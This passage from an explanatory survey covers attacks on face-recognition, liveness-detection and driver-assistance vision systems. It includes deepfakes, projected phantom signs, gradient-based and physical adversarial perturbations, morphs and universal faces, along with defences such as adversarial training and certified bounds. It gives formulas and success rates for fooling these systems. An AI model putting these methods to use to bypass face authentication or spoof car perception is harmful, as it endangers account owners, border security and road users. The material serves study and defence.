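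Unlike a stolen recording, a deepfake can do things the victim never did. A saved voice message contains only the words the victim spoke, so a bank can defeat it by asking the caller to repeat a random sentence, but a voice clone can speak that sentence. Likewise, a real-time face generator can show the head turning when prompted. The 1-in-256 calculation for random head movements applies only if the attacker has to prepare the video in advance, so it fails against a generator that reacts.

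The evidence an attack leaves depends on how it enters the system. Pooshideh classes a deepfake shown on a screen in front of the camera as a kind of video replay, with the same flatness and moiré patterns. A deepfake file sent directly to the detector has neither, and Pooshideh suggests that it might then count as a three-dimensional attack. A recording of the real victim injected in this way also lacks these traces, and Xu and colleagues expect it to pass easily.

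| | Shown to the camera | Injected behind the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine video of the victim | Traces of the screen | No traces in the picture |
| Deepfake of the victim | Traces of the screen and possibly of the generator | Possibly traces of the generator |

All four are replay attacks by origin, because each uses the victim's features, but only the two in the left column are presentation attacks. Injected genuine video is the hardest case for image analysis, because every frame shows a live person. The defender has to establish that the file is new and comes from a real camera, for example by checking the device or setting a random task. Xu and colleagues rate this attack as less likely than an injected deepfake, presumably because the attacker needs suitable footage.

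Voice research divides attacks into physical and logical access, which conflates how someone made the speech with how it enters the system. A cloned voice played through a loudspeaker belongs to both categories because it carries traces of both the generator and the room. Face researchers have begun to test physical and digital attacks together. *UniAttackData+*, the dataset for a 2025 challenge with 137 teams, contains 14 physical and 40 digital attacks for each of 2,875 people. A detector trained on all 54 may still miss an attack that isn't in the dataset.

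### Projected signs and pedestrians

Cars with driver assistance are open to a similar attack. Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (*MobilBye*, 2019) tested Mobileye, a widely used system that warns drivers of hazards and reads traffic signs. They used a drone-mounted projector to show a false traffic sign to a moving car, varying the sign's colour, shape and size, the speed of projection and the surrounding light. Mobileye read the projection as a real sign. This was a presentation attack because the light entered through the camera's lens, although Nassi and colleagues write that they "injected" the signs.

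*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by some of the same researchers, extended the idea to projected pedestrians. ("ADAS" stands for advanced driver-assistance system.) According to Fitzsimmons and Czajka, the work showed that a car's vision system can mistake a brief, flat image for a solid obstacle. They see the same weakness in face recognition, because a camera discards depth. They also argue that a sharper sensor makes a system without some defence more vulnerable, because it captures a false image more faithfully.

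The car's classifier labels the projected image "pedestrian", as a person would, and an ordinary image-recognition test would count that answer as correct. The error comes afterwards, when the system treats the image as a real person on the road and brakes. Training the network on more photographs of pedestrians will not fix this, for the same reason that a better matcher does not stop a photograph of the owner from unlocking a phone.

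Depth measurements can help distinguish a real pedestrian, who has volume, from a projected one, where the sensor would find only flat tarmac. They are much less useful for signs, because real signs are also flat. A designer has to use the surroundings instead, such as whether the sign stands on a post beside the road and whether it stays there as the car approaches.

Even those checks may not settle what counts as genuine. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes phantom signs hidden in printed advertisements, which a car's classifier would mistake for road signs but nearby drivers would not notice. Because the signs are hidden, the attack partly resembles perturbation. An advertiser could cause the same mistake innocently by printing a large stop sign on a billboard. The sign would be solid, permanent and beside the road, but drivers would not have to obey it.

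False alarms are also more dangerous on the road. When PAD wrongly rejects a phone's owner, the owner tries again or types a passcode. A car that wrongly dismisses a real pedestrian as a projection may not have time to correct the mistake, so its designers have to tolerate a higher rate of successful attacks with projected phantoms than a bank would tolerate with photographs.

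## Perturbation attacks: changes that observers do not notice

An attacker needs a sample of the target for a replay attack, but information about the classifier for a perturbation attack. If the classifier chooses from a fixed list of people, its parameters already contain what it has learnt about each person. A face lock compares embeddings instead, so the attacker also needs the owner's template, a picture from which to compute one, or a score that depends on the template.

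### The attack as an optimisation

Let J(*x*, *k*) be the loss of picture *x* for class *k*, a number that is low when the classifier gives class *k* a high probability. The attacker looks for the change δ that brings this loss down furthest without altering any pixel by more than a limit ε:

minimise J(*x* + δ, *k*) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

Researchers often write the limit as a fraction of the 8-bit brightness scale, so 4/255 means four grey levels. Another version replaces the limit with a penalty and minimises J(*x* + δ, *k*) + α‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. A larger α favours a smaller change, even if the loss is higher.

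The gradient *g* lists how each pixel affects the loss: *g*ᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel *i* gets brighter. Developers train networks by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and the same procedure gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. For a small change,

J(*x* + δ, *k*) ≈ J(*x*, *k*) + *g*₁δ₁ + *g*₂δ₂ + … + *g*ₙδₙ

Each term involves only one pixel, so the attacker can minimise the terms separately. Where *g*ᵢ is positive, the pixel should get darker by ε, and where it is negative, brighter by ε:

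δᵢ = −ε × sign(*g*ᵢ)

The loss then falls by about ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* is the average size of the *g*ᵢ. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, as it did in the weighted-sum classifier, whose gradient is its list of weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this step as the "fast gradient sign method" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their version raises the loss for the correct class instead of lowering it for a target class. On a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it increased the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Changing each pixel by about one grey level made GoogLeNet, a leading network at the time, mislabel a photograph.

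Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted but proposed a different one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested the central assumption of Goodfellow's explanation, that a network is linear in the region around an input. The measurements contradicted this assumption, and networks were less linear in the direction of the gradient step than in a random direction. Many small effects still add up, but the approximation above holds only over a short distance. Most later attacks therefore take a series of small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

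### Impersonation and avoiding recognition

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula et al., 2016) distinguishes impersonation, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong identity, from dodging, in which any wrong identity will do. An impersonator minimises the loss for the target class *k*, while a dodger maximises the loss for the true class *y*. What ISO/IEC calls biometric concealers are dodgers, as is an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign.

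Dodging is usually easier than impersonation. Sharif and colleagues altered only the frames of a pair of glasses in digital pictures of faces. All their dodging attempts succeeded. Impersonation also succeeded every time on networks trained to recognize 10 and 143 people, but 92% of the time on one trained to recognize 2,622. They suggest that in the larger network, the regions assigned to other people lie between the attacker and some targets, so the picture has to cross several boundaries.

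### How the needed change varies between faces

An impersonator also has to keep the change small, and how small it can be depends on the two faces. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, using VGG-Face, the same 2,622-person network. They knew its parameters and altered digital pictures directly, in steps, until the network returned the target's name. They reported the size of each change as a noise level, the square root of the average squared change, in grey levels. From looking at examples, they judged that the noise becomes easy to see above a level of about 2.

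One picture of the novelist Michael Crichton needed a noise level of 0.88 to pass as one actor and 2.26 to pass as another. Across four attackers and ten targets, the required noise level ranged from 1.23 to 5.96. When the noise level was limited to 1.5, attackers succeeded against only 10.4% of randomly chosen targets.

Attackers passed more easily as people who resembled them. Young white men could pass as one another 26% of the time at a limit of 1.5, more than twice the average. At a limit of 2, they could pass as young white women or older white men about 40% of the time, and as young black men 32% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on colour than on shape or texture. But most people in the dataset are white, and all the attackers in this comparison were young white men, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a difference in skin colour from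 the effect of having fewer black faces in training. Testing young black men against one another would have helped to separate the two.

Individual attackers differed even more. At a limit of 2, one young white woman could pass as 58% of the other people in the dataset, while a young Indian man could pass as 6.5%.

These results are compatible with those of Sharif and colleagues, who altered whole faces on the same network and succeeded every time, but set no limit on the change. Their average change was 1.7 grey levels, including the easier dodging attacks. Both studies support the conclusion that an attacker who controls every pixel can almost always impersonate somebody, but that for most pairs of faces the change is close to or past the point where people might notice it.

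### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker who doesn't know a model's parameters can't compute its gradient, but can develop the changes on a surrogate model and try to transfer them to the target. Li and colleagues tried 10,000 of their altered faces on a second network, AlexNet, which they had adapted to recognise the same people. AlexNet misidentified most of the faces, so the changes still worked as dodging attacks, but they failed as impersonations because it identified none of the faces as the intended victim.

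This probably understates how well altered pictures can transfer between networks. Li and colleagues stopped altering each picture as soon as the first network accepted it, so the pictures lay only just inside the target's region, and a slightly different boundary would exclude them. Larger changes might have transferred better, though they would also have been easier to see. The study also tested only one pair of networks.

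The other way is to query the model repeatedly, changing the input and checking whether the score improves. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so estimating a single gradient by changing them one at a time would take about 150,000 queries. Practical methods change many numbers at once and keep the changes that help. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an evolutionary search of this kind to find images on which two classifiers disagree. The search varied 130 settings of an image generator instead of individual pixels, and tried 22 candidates per round for at most 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 images. This wasn't a perturbation attack, because there was no original image to preserve, but it shows what a search can find without gradients.

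Such a search needs scores or probabilities from the classifier. Against a face lock, which reveals neither, transfer is the more realistic route.

### What counts as unnoticed

By definition, a perturbation attack leaves the original class recognisable to an observer. Researchers use at least three tests for whether a change is hidden, and these tests produce different results.

The simplest way to define an unnoticeable change is to limit how much the pixels can change. This lets researchers compare defences on equal terms, but the limit doesn't match what people notice. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel of a handwritten digit to change by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can plainly see a change of that size, though they can still read the digit.

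A stricter test is whether people think anything looks wrong. Sharif and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous if neither a person at the scene nor someone viewing the camera's images would notice that an attack is taking place. Testing this requires an experiment with people, and the result depends on who they are and how carefully they look.

An attack can also be inconspicuous if the change is visible but looks innocent. Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because people commonly wear them. A wearer who is misidentified can blame the system. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues altered a real stop sign with black and white stickers, which a driver might take for vandalism.

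| | Small change to the pixels | Nothing looks wrong | Visible but innocent-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over a whole picture | Yes | Usually | Does not apply, as there is no visible object |
| Glasses with a printed pattern | No | Depends on the pattern | Yes, where people may wear glasses |
| Stickers on a stop sign | No | No, to anyone who looks closely | Yes, if drivers take them for vandalism |

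The glasses fail the pixel test. They cover about 6.5% of the picture. If their pattern changes those pixels by 100 grey levels, the noise level is 100 × √0.065, or about 25. That is more than ten times the level at which Li and colleagues could easily see noise. A guard may still pay no attention to the glasses, but even a plain pair would stand out at a border gate where travellers have to take their glasses off.

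Perturbations also vary in how noticeable they are. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the same four researchers reported glasses that were less conspicuous than earlier ones and fooled face recognition more reliably.

People can notice the result of a sticker attack even if they overlook the altered object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that anyone who inspects the sign can see such alterations. The stickers also stay in place after the intended car has gone by, and if car after car drives through the junction, passengers will become suspicious even if they haven't seen the stickers.

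The condition that observers do not notice the change makes better sense if it depends on which class somebody would assign to the input if they looked at it. A thief's face with a strange pattern painted on it is still the thief's face, so it remains a perturbation, however odd it looks. If only observers who were present counted, a thief alone with a stolen phone could meet the condition with any alteration, even a perfect mask of the owner, and perturbation would be the same as replay. Considering a hypothetical observer keeps the two kinds of attack distinct, but it doesn't measure the risk, since a thief who is alone gains nothing by making the pattern faint unless somebody later reviews the pictures or a program screens them.

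### Distance, angle and light

An attacker who edits a digital file can set the value of every pixel, but one who has to get past a camera can only alter a physical object, and the camera then introduces further changes. Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned a perturbation and found an average error of 22.9 grey levels per pixel, about 13 times the average change in their whole-face attacks.

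That comparison alone doesn't prove that printing removes a faint pattern, because random errors largely cancel in the network's sums while the attacker's changes add up. Other distortions do more damage to the pattern. A printer can't reproduce some colours, and blur averages neighbouring pixels, which wipes out fine detail. The same sign also fills fewer pixels from further away, and its shape and colours change with the viewing angle and the light.

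The usual answer is to optimise over many conditions at once. Let *t* be one combination of distance, angle and light, and *t*(*x* + δ) the picture the camera would take under it. The attacker then minimises the average loss over a range of conditions *T*:

minimise the average of J(*t*(*x* + δ), *k*) over all *t* in *T*

A change that works only from straight ahead does badly on this average, so the search moves towards patterns that work from many positions. The resulting pattern may still fail in conditions outside *T*, such as heavy rain if the attacker simulated only dry weather.

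A change that works on several pictures of a person is easier to see than one that works on a single picture. When Li and colleagues looked for one change that worked on several pictures of the same attacker, the noise level required in their example rose from 1.75 for one picture to 3.60 for two and 7.89 for three. Across randomly chosen pairs of people, with the noise level limited to 2, the success rate fell from 39.9% for one picture to 2.3% for two and 0.6% for three. Real faces move and the light on them varies, so these results are a strong reason to doubt that an attacker could use an invisible pattern to impersonate somebody at a camera. They also explain why physical attacks mostly use visible objects.

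Sharif and colleagues optimised their glasses over a set of pictures of the wearer, and favoured smooth patterns and printable colours. Three of the researchers then wore the printed glasses in front of a camera. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of pictures. In four of the six impersonations, the network returned the target's name in 88% to 100% of pictures, and in the other two in about 16%. When the researchers also required the network to reach a confidence threshold, the success rates of the two weak impersonations fell to zero and that of one stronger impersonation fell from 88% to 48%. The setting favoured the attackers, because they stood at a fixed distance in a windowless room with neutral expressions, and the networks were trained to distinguish only 10 or 143 people.

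Eykholt and colleagues also tested their stickers outdoors. The network they attacked gave the stop sign the wrong label they had chosen in all the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. In the laboratory, that label was a 45 mph speed limit, according to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

These results started a dispute. Eykholt and colleagues had attacked a classifier, which labels a picture of a sign that has already been cropped from the scene. A car more often uses an object detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied the same year that the attack did not work on standard detectors. But the signs had been designed to fool a classifier, so this was evidence about whether the attack transfers to detectors. It left open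 whether a sign designed for a detector would work.

### A projected perturbation: SLAP

Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, projected a coloured pattern onto a stop sign so that a car's software would no longer detect it. An attacker can switch a projector on for one car and off for the next, which stickers don't allow. The aim is dodging, and the attack counts as a perturbation because the sign is real, unlike those that Nassi and colleagues projected, and people still recognise it.

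A projector can only add light, so it can't turn red paint black. The researchers therefore shone 27 plain colours onto the sign and recorded how each looked to a camera. They used these recordings to model the colours they could achieve, then optimised the pattern over simulated distances, angles and brightness levels.

They set up the sign in a lecture theatre with an office projector two metres away, and filmed it with a phone from 1 to 12 metres and up to 30 degrees to either side. They tested two detectors, Yolov3 and Mask-RCNN, and two sign classifiers, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN, projecting a separate pattern for each. Without the projection, all four networks recognised the sign nearly all the time, with a few misses by Lisa-CNN. The next table shows the share of video frames in which each network missed the sign while the projector was on.

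| Light on the sign | Yolov3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux (dimmed hall) | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 97% | 14% | 57% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 18% | 0.4% | 13% | 69% |

The attack almost always worked in dim light and mostly failed at 600 lux. A clear sunrise gives about 400 lux and a sunny day about 18,000, so the method is limited to dusk, dawn and very dark days. Mask-RCNN was the most resistant, and sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, but it took up to 14 times as long as Yolov3 to process a frame.

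The researchers also drove a car towards the sign on a private road shortly before sunset, at 10 to 15 km/h, reusing the patterns they had computed indoors. Both classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and both detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The car was moving slowly, and the software only labelled recorded video. The test doesn't show whether a complete self-driving car, which may combine many frames with a map, would have driven on.

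Patterns made for the two classifiers fooled the detectors in only 28% to 41% of frames at 120 lux, and in less than 5% at 300 lux. This fits the 2017 dispute, in which detectors were fairly safe from attacks designed for classifiers but not from attacks designed for detectors. Patterns made for detectors could transfer much better. Those made for Mask-RCNN fooled Yolov3 in 99% of frames at 120 lux, and patterns for either detector fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service in every frame tested at that light level, all from within six metres.

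Lovisotto and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on altered pictures. At 120 lux, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.06% for Lisa-CNN and to 20% for Gtsrb-CNN, and lowered each network's ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They acknowledge that they didn't design new projections against the retrained networks, which a determined attacker would do. Robustness figures like these can be too high. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, and found that the published robustness of most was more than 10 percentage points too high.

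### Adversarial training

Retraining on altered pictures is called adversarial training. In each round, the developer attacks the current version of the network and trains it to give the altered pictures their correct labels. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, the developer looks for the θ that minimises the average of

max J(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the most damage an attacker can do within the limit, and training reduces it. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the error rate on altered pictures fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

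Accuracy on perturbed photographs is much higher than in early results but still low for a security system. Reznik and colleagues give results for four robust networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with perturbations limited to four grey levels. The best, Swin-L, labelled 79.7% of photographs correctly when they were unaltered and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The weakest, ResNet-101, fell from 71.0% to 42.2%. These figures count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so an attacker who needed one particular label would succeed less often.

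*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones to measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the average gap was 17.5 points, though many of those comparisons used a similar design instead of an identical one. The most robust network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, was 93.6% accurate on unaltered pictures and 75.3% accurate under attack. The newest networks in the comparison date from 2024. All the networks classify objects, so the figures don't show how much adversarial training would raise a face lock's error rates.

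Training also takes longer. Training a network with a three-step attack on every picture takes roughly four times the computation of ordinary training, because each picture needs three passes for the attack and one for learning. The protection covers mainly the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* also summarises tests of 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy in the worst case was below random guessing.

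Adversarial training doesn't make a network classify pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other people predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks did no better than chance on the images made to produce disagreement between it and another network. Because the images were chosen to be divisive, these results are weak evidence about ordinary photographs. But 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, also agreed with people less often (67%) than people agreed with one another (81%). A network can therefore give stable labels within a few grey levels of every training photograph and still have class boundaries that differ from an observer's.

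### Certified bounds

AutoAttack can show that a network is vulnerable, but surviving it doesn't prove that no stronger attack exists. A certified defence proves that no change below a certain size can alter the decision. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build networks whose output can't change faster than a known rate *K*. If the output is *f*(*x*) and the decision changes at zero, then the decision is safe from every change whose length is less than

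|*f*(*x*)| / *K*

The length of a change is its straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. In the weighted-sum classifier, *K* is 1 and a stranger with a score of 0 is 3.7 below the threshold, so no change shorter than 3.7 can raise the score to the threshold. The successful change of 0.037 to each of 10,000 pixels has a length of exactly 3.7.

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network labelled 57.0% of photographs correctly and certified 41.2% against changes of length 36/255, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. A version trained for changes of length 1 labelled 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%. These are records for this type of network, but they come with a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

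The certified changes are also tiny. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1 is about 0.7 grey levels per colour value, and one of length 36/255 is about 0.09. The four grey levels allowed in the ImageNet tests of adversarial training can add up to a length of 6. With 6.5% of the picture changed by 100 levels, the change made by the glasses has a length of about 39, so certificates of these sizes give no protection against it.

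Randomised smoothing can certify almost any network. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the certified radius as

*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are cautious estimates of the winning class's and the runner-up's shares of the answers. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. More noise can extend the radius but makes the picture harder to classify. The guarantee is statistical, and each decision requires many passes through the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the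 sampling with a calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster.

### Checking the input

A developer can also screen or clean the inputs without changing the classifier. Cleaning has not worked well. Li and colleagues passed 100 altered faces through three standard noise filters, and the network still identified all 100 as the victims. The filters are designed to remove random noise, but the attack adds a deliberately chosen pattern.

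Lovisotto and colleagues tried to defend against the projections by randomly resizing and padding each picture before classifying it. This did almost nothing in dim light because the projections had been optimised to survive such changes. At 600 lux, the defence increased the share of frames in which Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign from 13% to 51%, because the model performed poorly on resized pictures.

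They also tested SentiNet, a program that looks for a small region with an unusually strong influence on the decision, such as a sticker. The projection covers the whole sign, and SentiNet passed it as normal in 93% to 100% of the frames tested.

A more promising check is to run the face through a second network. None of Li and colleagues' 10,000 altered faces passed as the victim on both of their networks, and they recommend requiring two networks to agree or checking several views of the face. Requiring agreement causes more false rejections. If each network wrongly rejects the owner 1% of the time, the pair will do so up to 2% of the time. Li and colleagues also attacked only one network at a time. An attacker who knew about the second could include both in the optimisation, which they did not test.

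## Attacks that fit two classes or none

Many face recognition systems run two networks on every input, a matcher and a PAD check, and an attacker has to get past both. The same picture can be a stolen sample for the matcher and an altered sample for the PAD check, so one attack can fit two classes. Other attacks use an input that came from no person or object, or depend on someone having changed the model beforehand, and may not fit any class.

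### What the definitions assume

Sorting attacks by the input's origin covers every case only if each input is a sample of some class, each alteration leaves the original class recognisable, and nobody has tampered with the model or its templates.

Zhao and colleagues broke the first of these premises by sending their classifiers random numbers, which are not a sample from any person. A fugitive who walks past a camera in a balaclava breaks the second. The balaclava changes the system's decision, but it also stops a guard from recognising the fugitive, so this isn't a perturbation attack. It isn't a replay either, because the balaclava imitates nobody. The obvious remedy is to require people to show their faces.

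The claim that no attack belongs to two classes assumes that one classifier makes one decision, and that copies of the target's features are easy to tell apart from changes to the attacker's own. Suppose an attacker wears glasses with a photograph of the target's eyebrows and cheekbones on their wide frames. The frames reproduce the target's features, as in a replay attack, but a guard would still recognise the attacker, as in a perturbation attack.

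*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) has a formula that shows how gradual the transition is. It distinguishes small changes to the input from replacement, in which a pattern *v* covers part of the original *x*₀:

*x*\* = *x*₀ ⊙ (1 − *m*) + *v* ⊙ *m*

The mask *m* is 1 where the pattern covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If *v* is a photograph of the victim and *m* is 1 everywhere, the photograph completely covers the attacker and the result is a plain replay. As the mask shrinks, observers start to see the attacker instead of the victim, but different observers do so at different points. A computed pattern avoids this ambiguity as long as people see no likeness to the victim in it.

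### Replays altered to pass PAD

A more common combination is a replay that the attacker has altered so that PAD classifies it as a live face. This is harder than altering an ordinary picture because PAD checks for the traces that a screen leaves. An attacker can compute a change that removes these traces from a file, but showing the file on a screen adds new ones.

Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019), in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, looked for image changes that would still work after the image was displayed and photographed again. They averaged over simulated differences in angle, position, blur and colour, as other researchers had done for stickers and glasses. Their test system located the face, identified the person and then checked the facial region for signs of a screen, a step called presentation attack detection (PAD). They showed 160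 pictures of nine people on a monitor to the system's phone camera, and PAD rejected all of the unaltered pictures.

| Method of altering the picture | Passed PAD as a file | Passed the whole system from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard methods, larger change | 77% to 100% | 27% to 42% |
| Five standard methods, smaller change | 86% to 100% | 9% to 28% |
| Method that allows for recapture, larger change | 100% | 82.5% |
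| Method that allows for recapture, smaller change | 100% | 75% |

PAD caused at least 93% of the new method's failures, and the matcher caused the rest by misidentifying a few pictures. An attacker who used the larger change and tried three different pictures of the same victim succeeded at least once 97% of the time. That rate would have been 99.5% if every victim had been equally easy to impersonate, but 12 of one person's 20 pictures failed. These figures are close to a best case for the attacker, who knew PAD's parameters and owned the same model of phone that the system used.

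Zhang and colleagues report the size of the changes as signal-to-noise ratios, which convert to noise of about 20 and 15 grey levels. Li and colleagues could easily see noise at far lower levels. Regardless of the noise, anyone standing nearby would have seen a monitor in place of a person.

PAD is a classifier with two classes, "live" and "artefact", and the attacker's target class is "live". The altered picture is a perturbation attack on PAD, because it starts as an artefact and an observer still sees an artefact, but it is a replay attack on the matcher. An unaltered photograph that PAD passes by mistake is a zero-effort attack on PAD, and the APCER is PAD's counterpart to the FMR. Training PAD on more kinds of artefact should reduce such mistakes, just as improving the matcher's recognition reduces false matches with strangers. Against altered pictures, the developer can use adversarial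 training or add a depth sensor, which can detect that a screen is flat even when its pixels have been changed.

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, achieved a similar effect with a printed portrait under coloured light. They knew only whether PAD had accepted or rejected each picture. More than 96% of the physical attacks passed PAD, and 88% passed the whole system. The attacker changes the lighting rather than the print, but the attack is still a replay for the matcher and a perturbation for PAD. Many entrances have no guard to notice the coloured light, and the people in the industry whom Cao and colleagues surveyed considered cheap, visible attacks more dangerous to commercial systems than sophisticated, invisible ones.

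A system may also check for duplicates and reject any recording it has received before. Tapal and Bagley argue that an altered brainwave recording would pass such a check because it looks new. An attacker who slightly changed the victim's recording would be making a replay attack on the matcher and a perturbation attack on the duplicate check.

### Morphs and pictures that match many people

According to NIST, a face recognition system may match a morph, a picture that blends two people's faces, to both people, so that each can assume the other's identity. In a typical case, someone entitled to a passport applies with a morph, and an accomplice travels on the passport. Because the photograph resembles both people, neither the passport office nor the border guard sees an obvious mismatch.

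The matcher accepts both people because the morph's embedding can be close enough to each of theirs. Suppose the embeddings of two unrelated people are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. If the network places the morph halfway between them, the morph is 45 degrees from each and has a similarity of 0.71 to both. A matcher with a threshold of 0.3 would accept either person. A threshold high enough to reject both would also reject many genuine travellers whose passport photographs are old.

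The two steps of the attack need separate labels. The picture submitted to the passport office is partly an artefact of the accomplice and partly a genuine sample of the applicant, so it falls between replay and perturbation. The accomplice at the border presents an unaltered face, which looks like a zero-effort attack, but the false match rate does not predict the result because the stored picture already contains the accomplice's features. Fitzsimmons and Czajka, who used a sheet of glass to blend two faces optically, also place their attack between the traditional definitions.

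Defences against morphs therefore belong mainly at enrolment. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations*, conclude that the threat falls significantly if the authority can trust how the photograph was taken. Where it can't, software can look for signs of blending, and some detectors are now accurate enough to be useful in practice. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported in May 2026 that morph detectors were improving but matchers were no better at resisting morphs. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) finds that detectors that examine a single image are fragile when morphs have been printed and scanned. NIST has also begun testing "demorphing" programs, which try to recover the original faces, according to its *FATE MORPH* page.

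A morph works only for the people blended into it. Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, tried to make one picture match almost everybody. They changed each pixel in a photograph of a real person by at most 10 grey levels, so that its embedding moved closer to those of thousands of other people at once. They then compared the altered photograph with 5,000 pictures of 1,000 people they had not used to compute the change.

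| Network | Strangers matched by the original photograph | Strangers matched by the altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| VGG2 | 6% | 99% |
| SphereFace | 11% | 66% |
| VGG | 10% | 32% |
| InsightFace | 7.5% | 23% |

Like master faces, this attack relies on the clustering of people's embeddings. If those embeddings were all at right angles to one another, a single embedding could reach a similarity threshold of *t* with at most 1/*t*² of them, which is 11 people at a threshold of 0.3. VGG2 matched the picture to 99% of 1,000 people, so its embeddings must be tightly clustered, as Amada and colleagues also conclude. Resistance to this attack therefore depends partly on how well the network separates people in general.

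Amada and colleagues also set very lenient thresholds, at the equal error rate, so unaltered photographs already matched 6% to 11% of strangers. Paik and Hwang tested their master faces at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and it is unknown how many people a universal picture would match at that setting. The Amada experiment also used digital files and networks whose parameters the attackers knew.

A universal picture is a perturbation attack when the attacker submits it to a matcher, because it starts as one person's photograph and people still recognise that person in it. It differs from the usual perturbation attack only in having many targets. But Amada and colleagues mainly considered enrolment. If someone registers the altered picture under their own name, they can still use the account, and so can many other people with their own unaltered faces. As with a morph, the authority can prevent this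 by taking the enrolment photograph itself.

### Pictures with no original

With an image generator, which produces pictures from written descriptions, an attacker can fool a classifier without having an original sample to alter.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, searched for descriptions that lead an image generator to draw pictures that a classifier gets wrong. They used a sentence with blanks for details such as the number of animals, their colour and posture, the background and the weather. For each of ten animals, they filled the blanks at random to make 20 descriptions and had Midjourney, a commercial generator, draw them. A program then recombined the descriptions whose pictures ResNet-101, a standard classifier, most often got wrong, and repeated this for up to eight rounds.

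ResNet-101 mislabelled 84.7% of the final pictures, compared with 4.1% of those from plain requests such as "an image of dog". Random words alone raised the rate to 36.5%, so a large part of the effect came from putting animals in odd scenes. The words "green", "foggy" and "stretching" were especially common in the most successful descriptions.

Zhu and colleagues took the animal named in the description as the correct answer. If the generator drew something that barely looked like a cat, not labelling it a cat would still count as a classifier error. To limit this, the search also favoured pictures that another network scored as resembling the animal. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the pictures showed the right animal, and the average was 8.1 out of 10 with this precaution and 3.3 without it. Most of the errors were therefore probably real, but the 84.7% may be somewhat too high.

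The same conditions also cause errors in real photographs. Zhu and colleagues searched Google for scenes such as a cat stretching or a horse in fog. ResNet-101 mislabelled 42% of the 50 photographs they collected, compared with 14% of 50 found with random words. Other classifiers also mislabelled the generated pictures. Two that had undergone adversarial training, which does not cover changes as large as fog, did so 88% and 91% of the time. All the classifiers used designs from 2022 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to newer models trained on far more varied pictures.

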